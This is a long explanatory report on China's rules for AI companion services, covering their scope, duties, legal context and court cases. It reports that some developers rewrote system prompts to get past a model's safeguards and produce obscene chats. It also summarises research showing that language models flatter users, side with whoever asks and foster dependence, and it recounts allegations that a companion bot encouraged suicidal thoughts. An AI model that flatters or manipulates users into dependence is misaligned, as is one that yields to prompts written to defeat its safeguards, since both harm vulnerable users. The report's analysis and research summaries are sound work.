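# China's rules for human-like AI services: the December 2025 draft and the measures in force since July 2026

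## What the rules are and how they came about

The Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services are a Chinese regulation on AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. In April 2026, it and four other government departments issued the final measures, which took effect on 15 July. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), published that day by the state news agency Xinhua, describes the measures as the country's first dedicated effort to regulate such services.

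The legal term is "human-like interactive service" (拟人化互动服务). The main target is companion AI, meaning products built mainly for company, affection or emotional support, such as a chatbot that plays a friend or romantic partner. The measures don't cover customer service bots, work assistants and similar products unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, explained how companion chatbots work. The developer gives a large language model a set personality. The service remembers what the user has told it, and reinforcement learning (training that rewards responses according to feedback) keeps the personality consistent. The user gets a companion that answers at any hour and almost never causes friction. Xin thinks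 this appeals to young people who lead pressured lives and whose real relationships have let them down. Xin also sees a danger in it, because people who trust the companion disclose more, and each disclosure makes it easier for the system to find their weak points.

The size of China's companion AI market is uncertain. Xinhua cites a forecast that the whole Chinese AI market will grow from 1.2 trillion yuan (about 177 billion dollars) in 2025 to more than 1.8 trillion by 2028, but it credits this only to "the latest research" and gives no separate figure for companion AI. There is some evidence of demand. Xinhua's *AI breathes more emotional value into time-honored toy industry* (2026) describes a surge of toys with memory and a personality of their own. Legal Daily (法治日报) reported in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026) that one maker of a full-size companion robot announced more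 than 13,000 orders before its June 2026 launch event had finished. That is the seller's own count, and it doesn't show how many robots are in homes. This evidence fits the official line that the sector is growing fast, but it isn't enough to estimate the sector's size.

### Legal rank and timetable

In China, the constitution ranks above laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. Next come administrative regulations, which the State Council (the cabinet) issues, and then departmental rules (部门规章), which ministries and similar bodies issue for their own fields. The final measures are departmental rules, as the law professor Zhang Li noted in the interview with 法治日报. Although they are called "interim", they have no end date, and providers (the organisations or people offering these services to the public) already have to obey them.

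Because of their modest rank, the measures rely on higher-ranking texts. Article 1 bases them on texts including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Under Article 30, officials must look first to laws and administrative regulations for a penalty, and can use the measures' own sanctions only where those texts provide none. The measures rely on other texts partly because China has no statute devoted to AI, as two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 贾 and 龙 (2026), noted about the draft in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*.

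The CAC, in Chinese 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published the draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments by email and letter until 25 January 2026, a little over four weeks. The draft never had legal force. The final measures followed on 10 April 2026, and the CAC's four co-issuers were:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
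- the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
- the State Administration for Market Regulation

Article 4 puts the CAC in charge of coordination and has the other departments supervise within their own fields. Providers had about three months to prepare. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw custom personas (chatbot characters set up inside a larger app) from Doubao and Qwen, two of the best-known Chinese chatbots, on 15 July, the day the measures took effect (崔, 2026, *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*).

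### The earlier rules they join

China has regulated AI one application at a time. The first rules, in force since March 2022, cover recommendation algorithms. They require services that can sway public opinion to register their algorithms with the CAC (the "algorithm filing"), and they give users a way to turn off personalised recommendations, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, extend the filing duty to services that generate synthetic text, voices, images or virtual characters. The measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, govern services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China (国家互联网信息办公室, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). Rules on labelling AI-generated content came into force on 1 September 2025, together with a national standard that sets out the technical details.

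The new measures add to these earlier rules without replacing any of them. A client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), advises providers to keep complying with the older rules on filing, labelling, training data and complaints while they take on the new duties. That spring, ten departments also issued procedures for the ethics review of AI, and the CAC consulted on draft rules for digital virtual humans. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) treats these as parts of one response to AI that acts like a person.

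The older AI rules barely addressed emotional dependence. In a published question-and-answer on the generative AI measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, officials listed the problems as false information, infringement of personal information rights, data security and discrimination. The 2023 measures did include a call to combat addiction to AI, but Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe it as vague and say that no enforcement followed.

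China had long fought compulsive use of other digital technologies. It restricts the hours that minors may spend on video games, and it requires mobile internet providers to offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. Singer and Sheehan, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see the draft as the first time China applied such measures to AI. This seems right, and it helps explain why several of the duties, such as time reminders and guardian controls, resemble gaming regulation more than earlier AI regulation.

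### Why the CAC acted

Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that a CAC official named four concerns on the day the final measures came out. The official said the services might hurt children and teenagers, weaken information security online, endanger users' health or safety, and raise deeper ethical questions. The list is too general to show what persuaded the regulator to act.

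A fuller official commentary had come out with the draft. It was written by Li Qiangzhi, deputy director of a policy institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises it in English. Li's first concern was privacy, since these services handle people's most intimate thoughts and could leak or misuse them. Li also argued that very human-like design can foster irrational dependence and draw people away from real social life, and that weak age checks and content filters endanger vulnerable users' mental health and even their physical safety. Li's aims for the regulation, which address these concerns, were to uphold human dignity, guard against addiction and protect life.

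The incidents Li cited all happened abroad. Italy's data protection authority had penalised the companion app Replika and ordered it to suspend data processing and fix its age checks. In the United States, families had sued Character.AI, a platform where users talk to AI characters, alleging that it had induced suicidal behaviour in teenagers. In the best-known of these suits, which Singer and Sheehan describe, a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google after her son's suicide, alleging that he had become deeply attached to an AI character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

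The case has nevertheless been influential in China. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions cite it frequently, although no incident in China had received comparable publicity by February 2026. In July, Xin Yanyan's group at Fudan still discussed it near the start of a report on American companion AI, *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026). 贾 and 龙 also thought press reports of extreme incidents had sped up the drafting.

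In September 2025, three months before the draft, a leading Chinese standards body released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and responses. It already listed addiction to and dependence on human-like AI products as a risk, along with the power of such products to influence what users do. Singer and Sheehan trace that entry to the attention the Character.AI case had received, and they read the draft as a follow-up to it.

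Evidence from inside China is thinner. In 2025 the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 minors. Xinhua reports that over 60 percent had used AI and more than 20 percent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. A Zhejiang Daily commentary by 董 (2026), *给AI的“人情味”划条红线*, gives what appears to be the same result, but says pupils were describing moments when something was troubling them, which is much less alarming than a general preference for AI. 董 also cites a hospital team in Wenzhou that studied over 40,000 local pupils and found that about 13 percent had problems in daily life from overusing AI. Both surveys concern AI in general, so a pupil who relies on a homework chatbot could count the same as one with a virtual boyfriend. The results are a reason to worry about young people, but they can't show how much of the harm comes from companion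 products.

### The push to promote companion AI

The same government wants this industry to grow. In 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy and society, and the plan's goals explicitly include faster development of companion applications. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) cites that passage alongside the 2017 national AI plan, which already included assistants capable of emotional interaction. In making the official case for restricting companion AI, Li's commentary on the draft also cited the "AI+" plan, including its hope that AI would provide emotional support and help build a "warmer" society.

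Both aims are in the final measures. Article 3 encourages innovation and provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision that varies with the type and level of the service. Article 6 encourages providers to expand in cultural communication, childcare, companionship for older people and support for groups with particular needs. The measures therefore try to steer companion AI towards uses the state approves of rather than suppress it. Competition is also a factor. Singer and Sheehan point out that Chinese regulators had spent three years streamlining AI compliance to avoid holding back the country's developers, and they doubted that the CAC would apply the draft's strictest duties to every chatbot.

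Chen Liang, dean of a school of AI law in Chongqing, told Xinhua that the measures would move companies away from maximising immersion and engagement and towards healthier products. Whether companies respond that way depends largely on whether an AI companion that reminds people to log off can keep its paying customers.

### The duties in outline

The final measures have 32 articles and place most of the duties on providers. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, translates the measures in full into Japanese.

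| Subject | Articles | Main duties of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Banned content and conduct | 8 | Generate no illegal content and nothing that encourages self-harm; do not flatter users into dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions |
| Safety management | 9–11 | Review algorithms and ethics; control training data; never make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service |
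| Users in danger | 12–13 | Collect the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact; calm users in extreme distress; intervene and alert the contact when life is at risk or the user faces a major financial loss |
| Minors | 14, 17 | Offer no virtual relatives or partners to anyone under 18; obtain a guardian's consent for other services to children under 14; run a minor mode with time limits and guardian controls |
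| Older users | 15 | Give guidance and clear risk warnings; answer requests for help |
| Chat records and other interaction data | 16 | Protect the data; let users copy and delete it; obtain separate consent, meaning consent for that one use, before training models on sensitive personal information such as health data |
| Notices and exit | 18–19 | Tell users they are dealing with AI; remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use; stop when they ask to leave |
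| Closure and complaints | 20–21 | Announce a shutdown in advance where possible; handle complaints within a stated time |
| Assessment and filing | 22–23, 26 | Carry out a security assessment, a review of the service's own risks and safeguards, at launch and on reaching one million registered or 100,000 monthly users; send the report to the provincial CAC office; complete the algorithm filing |

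Article 25 requires app stores to check an app's assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Officials can summon a provider's managers for a formal talk, order corrections and, in serious cases, shut the service down. The measures themselves cap fines at 200,000 yuan, or about 30,000 dollars.

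## Which AI services the rules cover

Every duty in the final measures depends on Article 2, which defines a human-like interactive service. Between December and April, the CAC kept the core of that definition but narrowed the scope, mainly by adding the word "continuous" (持续性) and a paragraph of exclusions.

| | The draft | The final measures |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI imitates | Human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication style | The same traits of a "natural person" |
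| What it offers users | "Emotional interaction" | "Continuous" emotional interaction |
| Examples | None | Emotional care, companionship and support |
| Exclusions | None by type of service | Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education, scientific research and similar services, if they involve no continuous emotional interaction |
| Audience | The public within China | The public within China |
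| Who is a provider | An organisation or individual that uses AI to provide such a service (Article 30) | No definition |

Both the draft and the final measures apply regardless of medium, so a voice in a toy is treated the same as a chat window. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, which translates the final measures in full, describes a shift from covering all human-like AI to targeting services that may create long-term attachment or replace real relationships.

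The exclusions all apply only if the service does not offer continuous emotional interaction. A company therefore can't escape the rules by calling such a service a work assistant. Strictly speaking, the exclusions don't narrow the definition, since a service without such interaction would fall outside it anyway, but companies and officials can use the list to see which products to presume are outside. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told the reporter 崔 that the rules cover role-play and companion characters but not tools that perform tasks. That distinction works as a rule of thumb for most products.

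The measures don't define "continuous", which could mean one long conversation or a relationship that lasts for months. The reminder after two hours of continuous use doesn't resolve this, because it concerns session length and the Chinese text uses a different word there (连续). Sang's explanation suggests the longer period. In Sang's view, long-term memory and role settings can produce continuous emotional interaction because they make users feel that they are talking to a real person.

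Ma Yufei made a similar argument in 法治日报 in November 2026. Besides personality and memory, Ma stresses replies that respond to the user's mood. Their effect depends on how strong, frequent and well timed they are, so a regulator who checks messages one at a time will miss it. If Ma and Sang are right, a single emotional conversation isn't enough to bring a chatbot under the measures.

### Why the draft could have reached almost every chatbot

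The draft had no continuity requirement, and Singer and Sheehan explained that its wording, read literally, could cover most public chatbots. Nearly every public chatbot imitates a human personality to some degree in how it communicates, and most will also respond emotionally if the user starts an emotional conversation.

The draft's structure also supported the wide reading. It placed extra duties on "emotional companionship services", a term it left undefined. Providers of these services had to get a guardian's consent before serving minors, for example, and had to offer an easy way out of the conversation. If the draft had covered only companion AI, there would have been little reason to single out companionship services. The final measures have no such category, and the duty to let users leave now applies to every human-like interactive service.

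Chinese lawyers noticed the same vagueness. 贾 and 龙 asked whether the rules excluded conversations purely about knowledge or popular science. Geopolitechs thought "emotional interaction" was more like a description than a finished legal term, and found it unclear whether the rules covered general chatbots.

Singer and Sheehan doubted that the CAC wanted to regulate every chatbot this strictly, mainly because of the draft's rule on training data. Existing Chinese standards let companies train models on users' conversations unless the users opt out, but the draft would have made companies get each user's consent first. Applying this rule to all chatbots would have hurt almost every Chinese developer, and Singer and Sheehan presumed that CAC officials knew it. They were reasoning from the regulator's incentives, not from inside knowledge, but the scope of the April text supported their view.

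They also suggested a compromise, in which the rules would apply to a type of behaviour that many products can show. A general chatbot would then be covered only when it behaved like a companion. This would require a precise definition of when an ordinary conversation becomes an emotional one.

### Two proposals for defining emotional interaction

Hong Yanqing, a Chinese legal scholar, made a detailed proposal for the draft. Hong belongs to TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, which has called for submissions for a standard to accompany the rules. As Singer and Sheehan summarise it, Hong's test has three criteria:

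- The AI has a capability for recognising emotions, and that capability is active.
- What it recognises affects the model's output.
- The model shows a "structured empathetic style".

A dialogue that meets any two of these counts as emotional interaction.

Recognition must be active to affect an answer, so any dialogue that meets the second criterion also meets the first. A dialogue therefore qualifies if recognition affects the answer, or if recognition is active and the model has an empathetic style.

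The test's scope therefore depends heavily on what "emotion recognition" means. Some products have a separate component that classifies the user's mood from their voice or words. A large language model doesn't need one, because it can detect distress in the text while producing an answer. If this counts as recognition, almost any modern chatbot will meet the first two criteria as soon as a user sounds upset, and the test is nearly as broad as the draft was. If only a separate component counts, a developer could remove it and sell a virtual girlfriend outside the rules. Singer and Sheehan mention that Hong discussed the test's pitfalls, but their summary doesn't resolve this question.

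The test also doesn't account for time, so it could help officials decide what is "emotional" under the final measures, but not what is "continuous". SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected national standards to fill in such details, because numerical thresholds are hard to write into a high-level document.

董 and 汪, two Xiamen University scholars writing in Sun Yat-sen University's journal, think regulators don't need a complicated technical breakdown. They propose four signs of emotional interaction, not all of which a service must show: repeated exchanges with the same user; replies adapted to that user's history or preferences; comfort, companionship or efforts to keep up the relationship that go beyond the task; and a main purpose that resembles a human relationship rather than getting a job done.

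董 and 汪's signs cover memory and duration, which Hong's test leaves out. But they don't say how many signs are enough or which matter most, so a company and an official could apply them to the same product and disagree. Hong's test would probably be more predictable, though a developer could design around it more easily.

董 and 汪 also find the term "emotional interaction" in the final Article 2 too abstract. They worry that officials will apply the rules to low-risk services such as government help desks and teaching software. That would raise companies' costs and leave regulators less time for products that foster dependence. This criticism is only partly fair, because the third paragraph of Article 2 already excludes customer service and education where there is no continuous emotional interaction. 董 and 汪 don't discuss this exclusion.

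Their suggested replacement would cover services whose "main function or feature" is a lasting emotional relationship. It lists AI pets, virtual companions, some virtual idols, non-medical emotional support and products that simulate relatives, teachers or colleagues. It would exclude video game characters as long as their conversation stays within the game and avoids high-risk subjects such as self-harm. That exclusion would be useful because the final measures don't mention games, and a game character that remembers a player and flirts with them for months could easily fit the current definition.

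### Five products

The author reached the results below by applying Hong's test and the final definition. They aren't rulings by the CAC, and the details of a real product could change them.

| Product | Hong's test | Final definition |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner | Met in normal use | Inside |
| Homework tutor with a persona | Met if the tutor notices frustration and changes its reply | Outside while it sticks to teaching |
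| General assistant used as a confidant | Probably met when the user is upset | Unclear, but probably outside by default |
| AI toy | Met if the toy responds to the child's mood | Inside if it acts as a lasting companion |
| Customer-service bot | Met if the bot detects anger and softens its reply | Outside in ordinary use |

The virtual partner is the easy case. Its whole purpose is a continuing emotional relationship.

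Hong's test isn't enough on its own. A customer-service bot that detects an angry customer and switches to a calmer script meets the first two criteria, although the customer only wants a refund and may never come back. The final definition more sensibly excludes the bot, because the interaction isn't continuous.

A name and a cartoon voice don't by themselves make a homework tutor a companion. Geopolitechs said that whether the draft covered tutoring products would probably depend on the purpose of the interaction, the intent behind the design and the depth of the relationship. These factors are sensible to check under the final text too. A tutor that remembers a pupil's weak spots in algebra is still teaching, but the education exclusion becomes doubtful if it asks every evening about the pupil's quarrel with a friend. The redraft by 董 and 汪 doesn't resolve this, because it includes products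 that simulate a teacher-pupil relationship and excludes bots that explain school subjects, and a tutor with a strong persona could fit both descriptions.

AI toys vary even more. The research institute CCID, in *人工智能终端落地加速，情感陪伴产品点亮新赛道* (2025), classed dolls and plush toys with built-in AI models as emotional companionship products, but that market category doesn't determine whether the rules cover them. A plush bear that talks like a friend and remembers what a child told it last week fits the definition well, even though it doesn't look human. One that only plays songs and answers questions about dinosaurs doesn't fit. A robot pet that only purrs is harder to classify, because it may create attachment without imitating the personality of a "natural person".

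Physical products may also have to meet other rules. The law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2026) points to a new system of standards for humanoid robots and other embodied AI, which covers physical safety and responsibility for harm.

### When a general assistant becomes a confidant

General assistants are the most important unclear case because so many people already use them. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) reports that nearly half of the pupils in the China Youth and Children Research Center's 2025 survey turned to AI when something was troubling them. A second-year middle school pupil told the newspaper that AI listened carefully and that there was no need to fear blame. Many of the pupils surveyed were probably confiding in a general chatbot.

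The measures can reasonably be read to cover such an assistant, because the exclusions for question answering and work assistants apply only where there is no continuous emotional interaction. If a user comes back every night to talk about a divorce, and the assistant remembers the earlier conversations and replies with sympathy, the user is getting continuous emotional support in the ordinary sense of the phrase.

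The opposing argument is based on what the company provides. Article 2 applies to the provision of continuous emotional interaction services, and a company that offers a general assistant hasn't clearly provided one just because some users treat it that way. This reading fits the history of the text better, because narrowing the draft would have achieved very little if a few such users could bring almost any chatbot under the measures.

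The argument that an assistant is only a work tool gets weaker as companies add features. Han Kun (汉坤) says the risk of emotional influence arises when developers design an AI to respond to users' emotional needs over a long period. The argument would be hard to make for an assistant with lasting memory, a choice of personalities and unprompted messages asking how the user is feeling. The measures can also apply to part of an app. Article 22 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment when it adds functions for human-like interaction, which suggests that one companion feature can trigger duties inside a larger product. Doubao and Qwen withdrew their custom personas, the feature closest to the line between work tool and companion.

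If the narrower reading leaves a general assistant outside the measures, a teenager who confides in it doesn't get their protections, including the duty to contact a guardian when the user expresses an intention to commit suicide. The older AI rules still apply, but they do little to fill this gap. The "main function or feature" wording that 董 and 汪 propose would probably exclude general assistants more firmly, since hardly any of them have emotional relationships as their main function.

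### Foreign providers and in-house use

Both the draft and the final measures apply to services offered to the public within China. Law firms disagree about whether this covers companies based abroad. 贾 and 龙 noted that the draft didn't limit providers to Chinese organisations, and that its wording could cover services offered into China from abroad. Latham & Watkins think the final measures are unlikely to apply to offshore providers, because the 2023 generative AI measures expressly apply to foreign providers, while the new measures don't mention foreign providers.

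The territorial phrase is the same in the draft and the final text, so the change between them doesn't explain the disagreement. The phrase describes where the users are, which favours the reading by 贾 and 龙. But a provider has to send its security assessment to the CAC office of the province where it is located, and a company with no presence in China has no such office, so the drafters seem to have had domestic companies in mind. A foreign developer that markets a companion app to people in China would still be taking a risk by assuming the measures don't cover it, and by Latham & Watkins's own account the generative AI measures would apply to it anyway.

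Geopolitechs read the draft as leaving out products aimed at users overseas, and the relevant phrase is unchanged in the measures now in force, which supports the same reading. On that reading, a Chinese company can run a companion app for foreign users without meeting these particular duties.

The generative AI measures expressly exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The new measures contain no such clause, so lawyers again have to rely on the word "public" to judge whether in-house use is covered. Latham & Watkins think internal use and research and development would probably fall outside the measures. This seems right for a laboratory testing an unreleased chatbot, but it also means that an employer could probably give staff its own wellbeing companion without following the measures, even if staff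 became attached to it.

### Who counts as the provider

Different companies may train the base model, adapt it to play a character, run the app and make the toy. Ma Yufei asked in 法治日报 which of them a technical standard should address. The measures also leave open which of them has the legal duties.

The draft defined a provider as any organisation or individual that used AI to provide a human-like interactive service, but it didn't explain what "provide" meant. 董 and 汪 object that the CAC deleted this definition from the final text without solving the problem. They distinguish a direct provider, which offers the service to users, from an indirect provider, which supplies a model, a programming interface or other key technology. The distinction matters for Article 11, on training data, because the article applies to providers that train models, and the company running a companion app may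 not have trained any.

董 and 汪 would make an indirect provider's responsibility depend on what it knows and can control. A company that supplies a general model and has no reason to know about a companion app built on it would owe only general duties, such as lawful training and basic security. If it knows or should know how its customer uses the model, and keeps supplying it without reasonable limits, it would be liable in proportion to its fault. Knowingly supporting an illegal or clearly dangerous service could also make it liable. They would also have model suppliers ban emotional manipulation in their terms of use, watch for high-risk uses, and restrict or cut off access when a customer's app poses a significant risk.

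This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, since a model supplier usually can't see an app's users or add a button to its screen. But the clause they drafted doesn't make that division, because it calls both kinds of company a "provider". Unless the CAC also rewrote the later articles, a model supplier would formally have to give users a reminder every two hours.

Someone who writes a custom persona and publishes it on a platform might have counted as a provider under the draft, which expressly included individuals. The final measures don't specify whether such a person is a provider. Sang told 崔 that the rules make platforms responsible for safety. This is more workable than holding persona writers responsible, because the platform holds the chat records and controls the memory, the age checks and the exit button.

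## Banned content, flattery and emotional manipulation

Article 8 of the final measures, which replaced Article 7 of the draft, lists what a human-like interactive service must not do. Part of the list repeats bans that have applied to the Chinese internet for years. The rest covers how the AI treats its users and will be much harder for officials to apply.

### Content that was already banned

Both versions forbid content that endangers national security, spreads obscenity, gambling or violence, incites crime, spreads rumours or defames people. The final text adds subversion, separatism, terrorism and "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that contradict the Communist Party's version. The draft banned only rumours that disrupt economic and social order, and the final text drops that limit.

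The draft banned extracting "classified or sensitive information", and the measures in force specify state, work and trade secrets, personal privacy and personal information. The Chinese verb for "extracting" (套取) suggests getting information by trickery, so a companion AI can presumably still ask how a medical appointment went. A broader reading would be awkward for companion AI, because a good companion asks personal questions all the time.

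The opening words of the draft article applied it to "the provision and use" of these services, so a user who coaxed a chatbot into writing pornography could have broken the rule along with the company. The final version, Article 8, applies only to providing the services, so it makes the provider alone responsible for what the companion produces. Users are still regulated under the 2023 generative AI measures, which cover both provision and use.

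### The Alien Chat case

Prosecutors had used criminal obscenity law against companion apps well before the measures took effect. One such app, Alien Chat, offered young people intimacy and emotional support from AI characters. According to the trial court's findings, as summarised by the Jiangsu newspaper Yangtse Evening Post, the developers connected the app to a foreign language model in 2023. They then wrote and revised its system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages) to get past the model's moral limits, which allowed it to keep producing obscene text. The app gained 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom paid, and took in more than 3.63 million yuan in membership fees.

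Police arrested two people in April 2024 after a user complained. Examiners then took a random sample of 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of their 12,495 chats, or 29 percent, as obscene. 141 of the users had at least one such chat. The sample left out free users, so the share across the whole app could be quite different.

In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted both defendants of producing obscene materials for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. They appealed. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the court adjourned the January hearing to wait for expert opinions on the technology. One dispute was whether the system prompt had caused the obscene output. A defence lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, argued that an experiment could settle this and asked the court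 for one, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026). An expert chosen by the court testified in May, mainly on whether the model had obvious defects.

In its final judgment on 3 December 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene materials for profit and left both sentences unchanged. The Beijing News learned the outcome from a defendant's family, and its report gives no reasons for the change. The police had sent the case forward as one of producing, the prosecutors charged disseminating, and the trial court went back to producing. The charges differ on whether a developer is the author of what a model writes in a private chat or only the person who passes it on, and the final conviction covers both.

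A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, did explain its reasoning in a similar case, which 法治日报 reported in November 2026. Six people had broken a model's safeguards and sold sexual chats and images on an overseas platform. They argued that the users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output, so they were its producers. The six were sentenced to between three years and one month and three years and ten months, and none appealed. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, sensibly cautioned that AI can produce thousands of items at a keystroke, so courts should discount inflated counts when sentencing and treat closed conversations differently from public distribution.

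Both cases concern conduct from before July 2026, so the new measures did not apply. The people involved also removed safeguards on purpose, which leaves open how a court would treat a provider whose users bypassed safeguards that normally worked. Much material also falls short of criminal obscenity. Li Di, who runs the AI company Nextie, told China Newsweek that scantily dressed characters with suggestive tags are still in a grey area, where officials will have to use judgement.

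### Conduct towards the user

The second group of bans changed more between December and April.

| Conduct | The draft, Article 7 | The final measures, Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging, glorifying or hinting at suicide or self-harm | Banned | Banned |
| Verbal abuse that harms dignity and mental health | Banned | Banned |
| False promises | Banned if they seriously affect the user's behaviour | Not mentioned |
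| Damage to real relationships | Banned in general terms | Banned in connection with over-catering, dependence or addiction |
| Excessively catering to users | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Emotional manipulation | Banned if it harms dignity and mental health | Banned if it leads to unreasonable decisions and harms the user's lawful rights |
| Misleading information and "emotional traps" | Banned if they lead to unreasonable decisions | Not named, but "other means" of inducing such decisions are covered |

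The ban on encouraging self-harm is separate from the duty to respond when a user is suicidal, so a chatbot that changes the subject may comply with the ban but still fail to meet the duty.

The ban on false promises would have been hard to apply to companion AI, because a character playing a partner makes promises that no company can keep. China Newsweek interviewed a woman whose boyfriend had died in a car accident in June 2026. She built a custom persona from his voice and their memories, and it told her that it would always watch over her. Four days after she finished it, she learned that the platform was withdrawing the feature. It is unclear whether the draft would have treated the persona's promise as illegal or as part of a fiction she had set up herself. Dropping the ban from the final text avoided this question, but it also means that regulators cannot use the ban against characters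 that promise, for example, to meet a user in person.

The ban on manipulation is also narrower now. The draft banned emotional manipulation that damaged a user's mental health. Under the current measures, an official has to find that the manipulation led the user to make an unreasonable decision and harmed the user's lawful rights. Han Kun gives improper spending and investment advice as examples. These fit well because a payment leaves a record. An AI companion that makes someone miserable with displays of jealousy, without getting them to do anything, is harder to cover under this item. Other items in the list may apply if the jealousy turns into abuse or creates dependence. If it appears only when the user tries to log off, the separate rule on leaving a conversation applies.

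The grammar of the over-catering ban is also ambiguous. The ban lists excessive catering and inducing emotional dependence or addiction, followed by a comma and then harm to the user's real relationships. Officials could read the harm as another forbidden act, but it reads more naturally as a result they have to show, since the item on manipulation has the same structure and ends with harm to lawful rights. On that reading, a provider breaks the rule only when flattery or dependence damages the user's real relationships, and the provider will rarely have evidence of that beyond what the user says in the chat.

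Commentators give two reasons for protecting the friendships of adults who prefer a chatbot. Xin Yanyan, who compared the draft with American state laws, thinks the Chinese approach treats artificial intimacy as a risk to a person's social ties and to shared values, while the American laws let adults choose for themselves except in extreme cases such as suicide. Han Kun argues more practically that an AI that is always patient and positive may change what people expect from each other and weaken their ability to get along. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, made much the same argument to China Newsweek, singling out the ability to resolve emotional conflicts. The argument is plausible, but neither Han Kun nor Zhang cites a measurement of this effect.

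### Can anyone measure over-catering?

Over-catering is close to what AI researchers call "sycophancy", a model's tendency to give users the answers they want to hear. Sycophancy can arise unintentionally, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models for flattery in *ELEPHANT*. They used requests for personal advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. On average, the models' answers protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human answers did. The researchers also presented the same moral conflicts from each side in turn. In 48 percent of cases, the models supported whichever side was asking.

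A second paper from the same group, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), examined how sycophancy affects people. Models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

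These results come close to what Article 8 describes, which is flattery that keeps users coming back and makes them worse at resolving quarrels. They are the best evidence so far that the CAC is addressing a real problem. But the experiments measured what people intended to do after short conversations, not whether their friendships later ended. They also tested advice in English, and the effects may be quite different for a Chinese user who has been talking to a virtual boyfriend for months.

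The two-sided method looks like the most promising regulatory test. An official could write 200 everyday conflicts in Chinese, put each one to a companion from both sides, and count how often it agreed with both. The method doesn't need a human standard of how much agreement is normal. This helps because strangers on Reddit may be blunter than a friend would be. But the method doesn't define "excessively", so someone would still have to decide whether 20 or 48 percent is too much. The score also wouldn't show that any particular user had become dependent.

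Such a test also has the weakness that Ma Yufei saw in checking messages one at a time. Liu Wei, who runs a human-computer interaction laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, made the same point to China Newsweek and suggested that officials look at four things:

- the companion's scripts, such as lines that claim an exclusive bond or run down the user's real relationships
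- how the company runs and earns money from the service
- usage data that show long, immersive sessions likely to crowd out social life
- the values in its replies, such as going along with a user's negative thoughts without any attempt to talk them round

This is one researcher's proposal, with no official standing, and it doesn't include thresholds either. It has the advantage of using records that a provider already holds. 董 and 汪 want risk testing before a service launches. A sycophancy score could be part of that testing, with Liu's usage data added later. There is no agreed test yet. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Xinhua on the day the measures took effect that supporting standards were still to come.

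### An ordinary comforting reply and a probable breach

Suppose an adult tells her AI companion about a quarrel with her sister. The companion replies that the sister's remark sounds hurtful and that it makes sense to be upset, then asks whether she wants to think about what to say to her sister tomorrow. This reply is warm and takes the user's side to some extent, but nothing in Article 8 forbids it.

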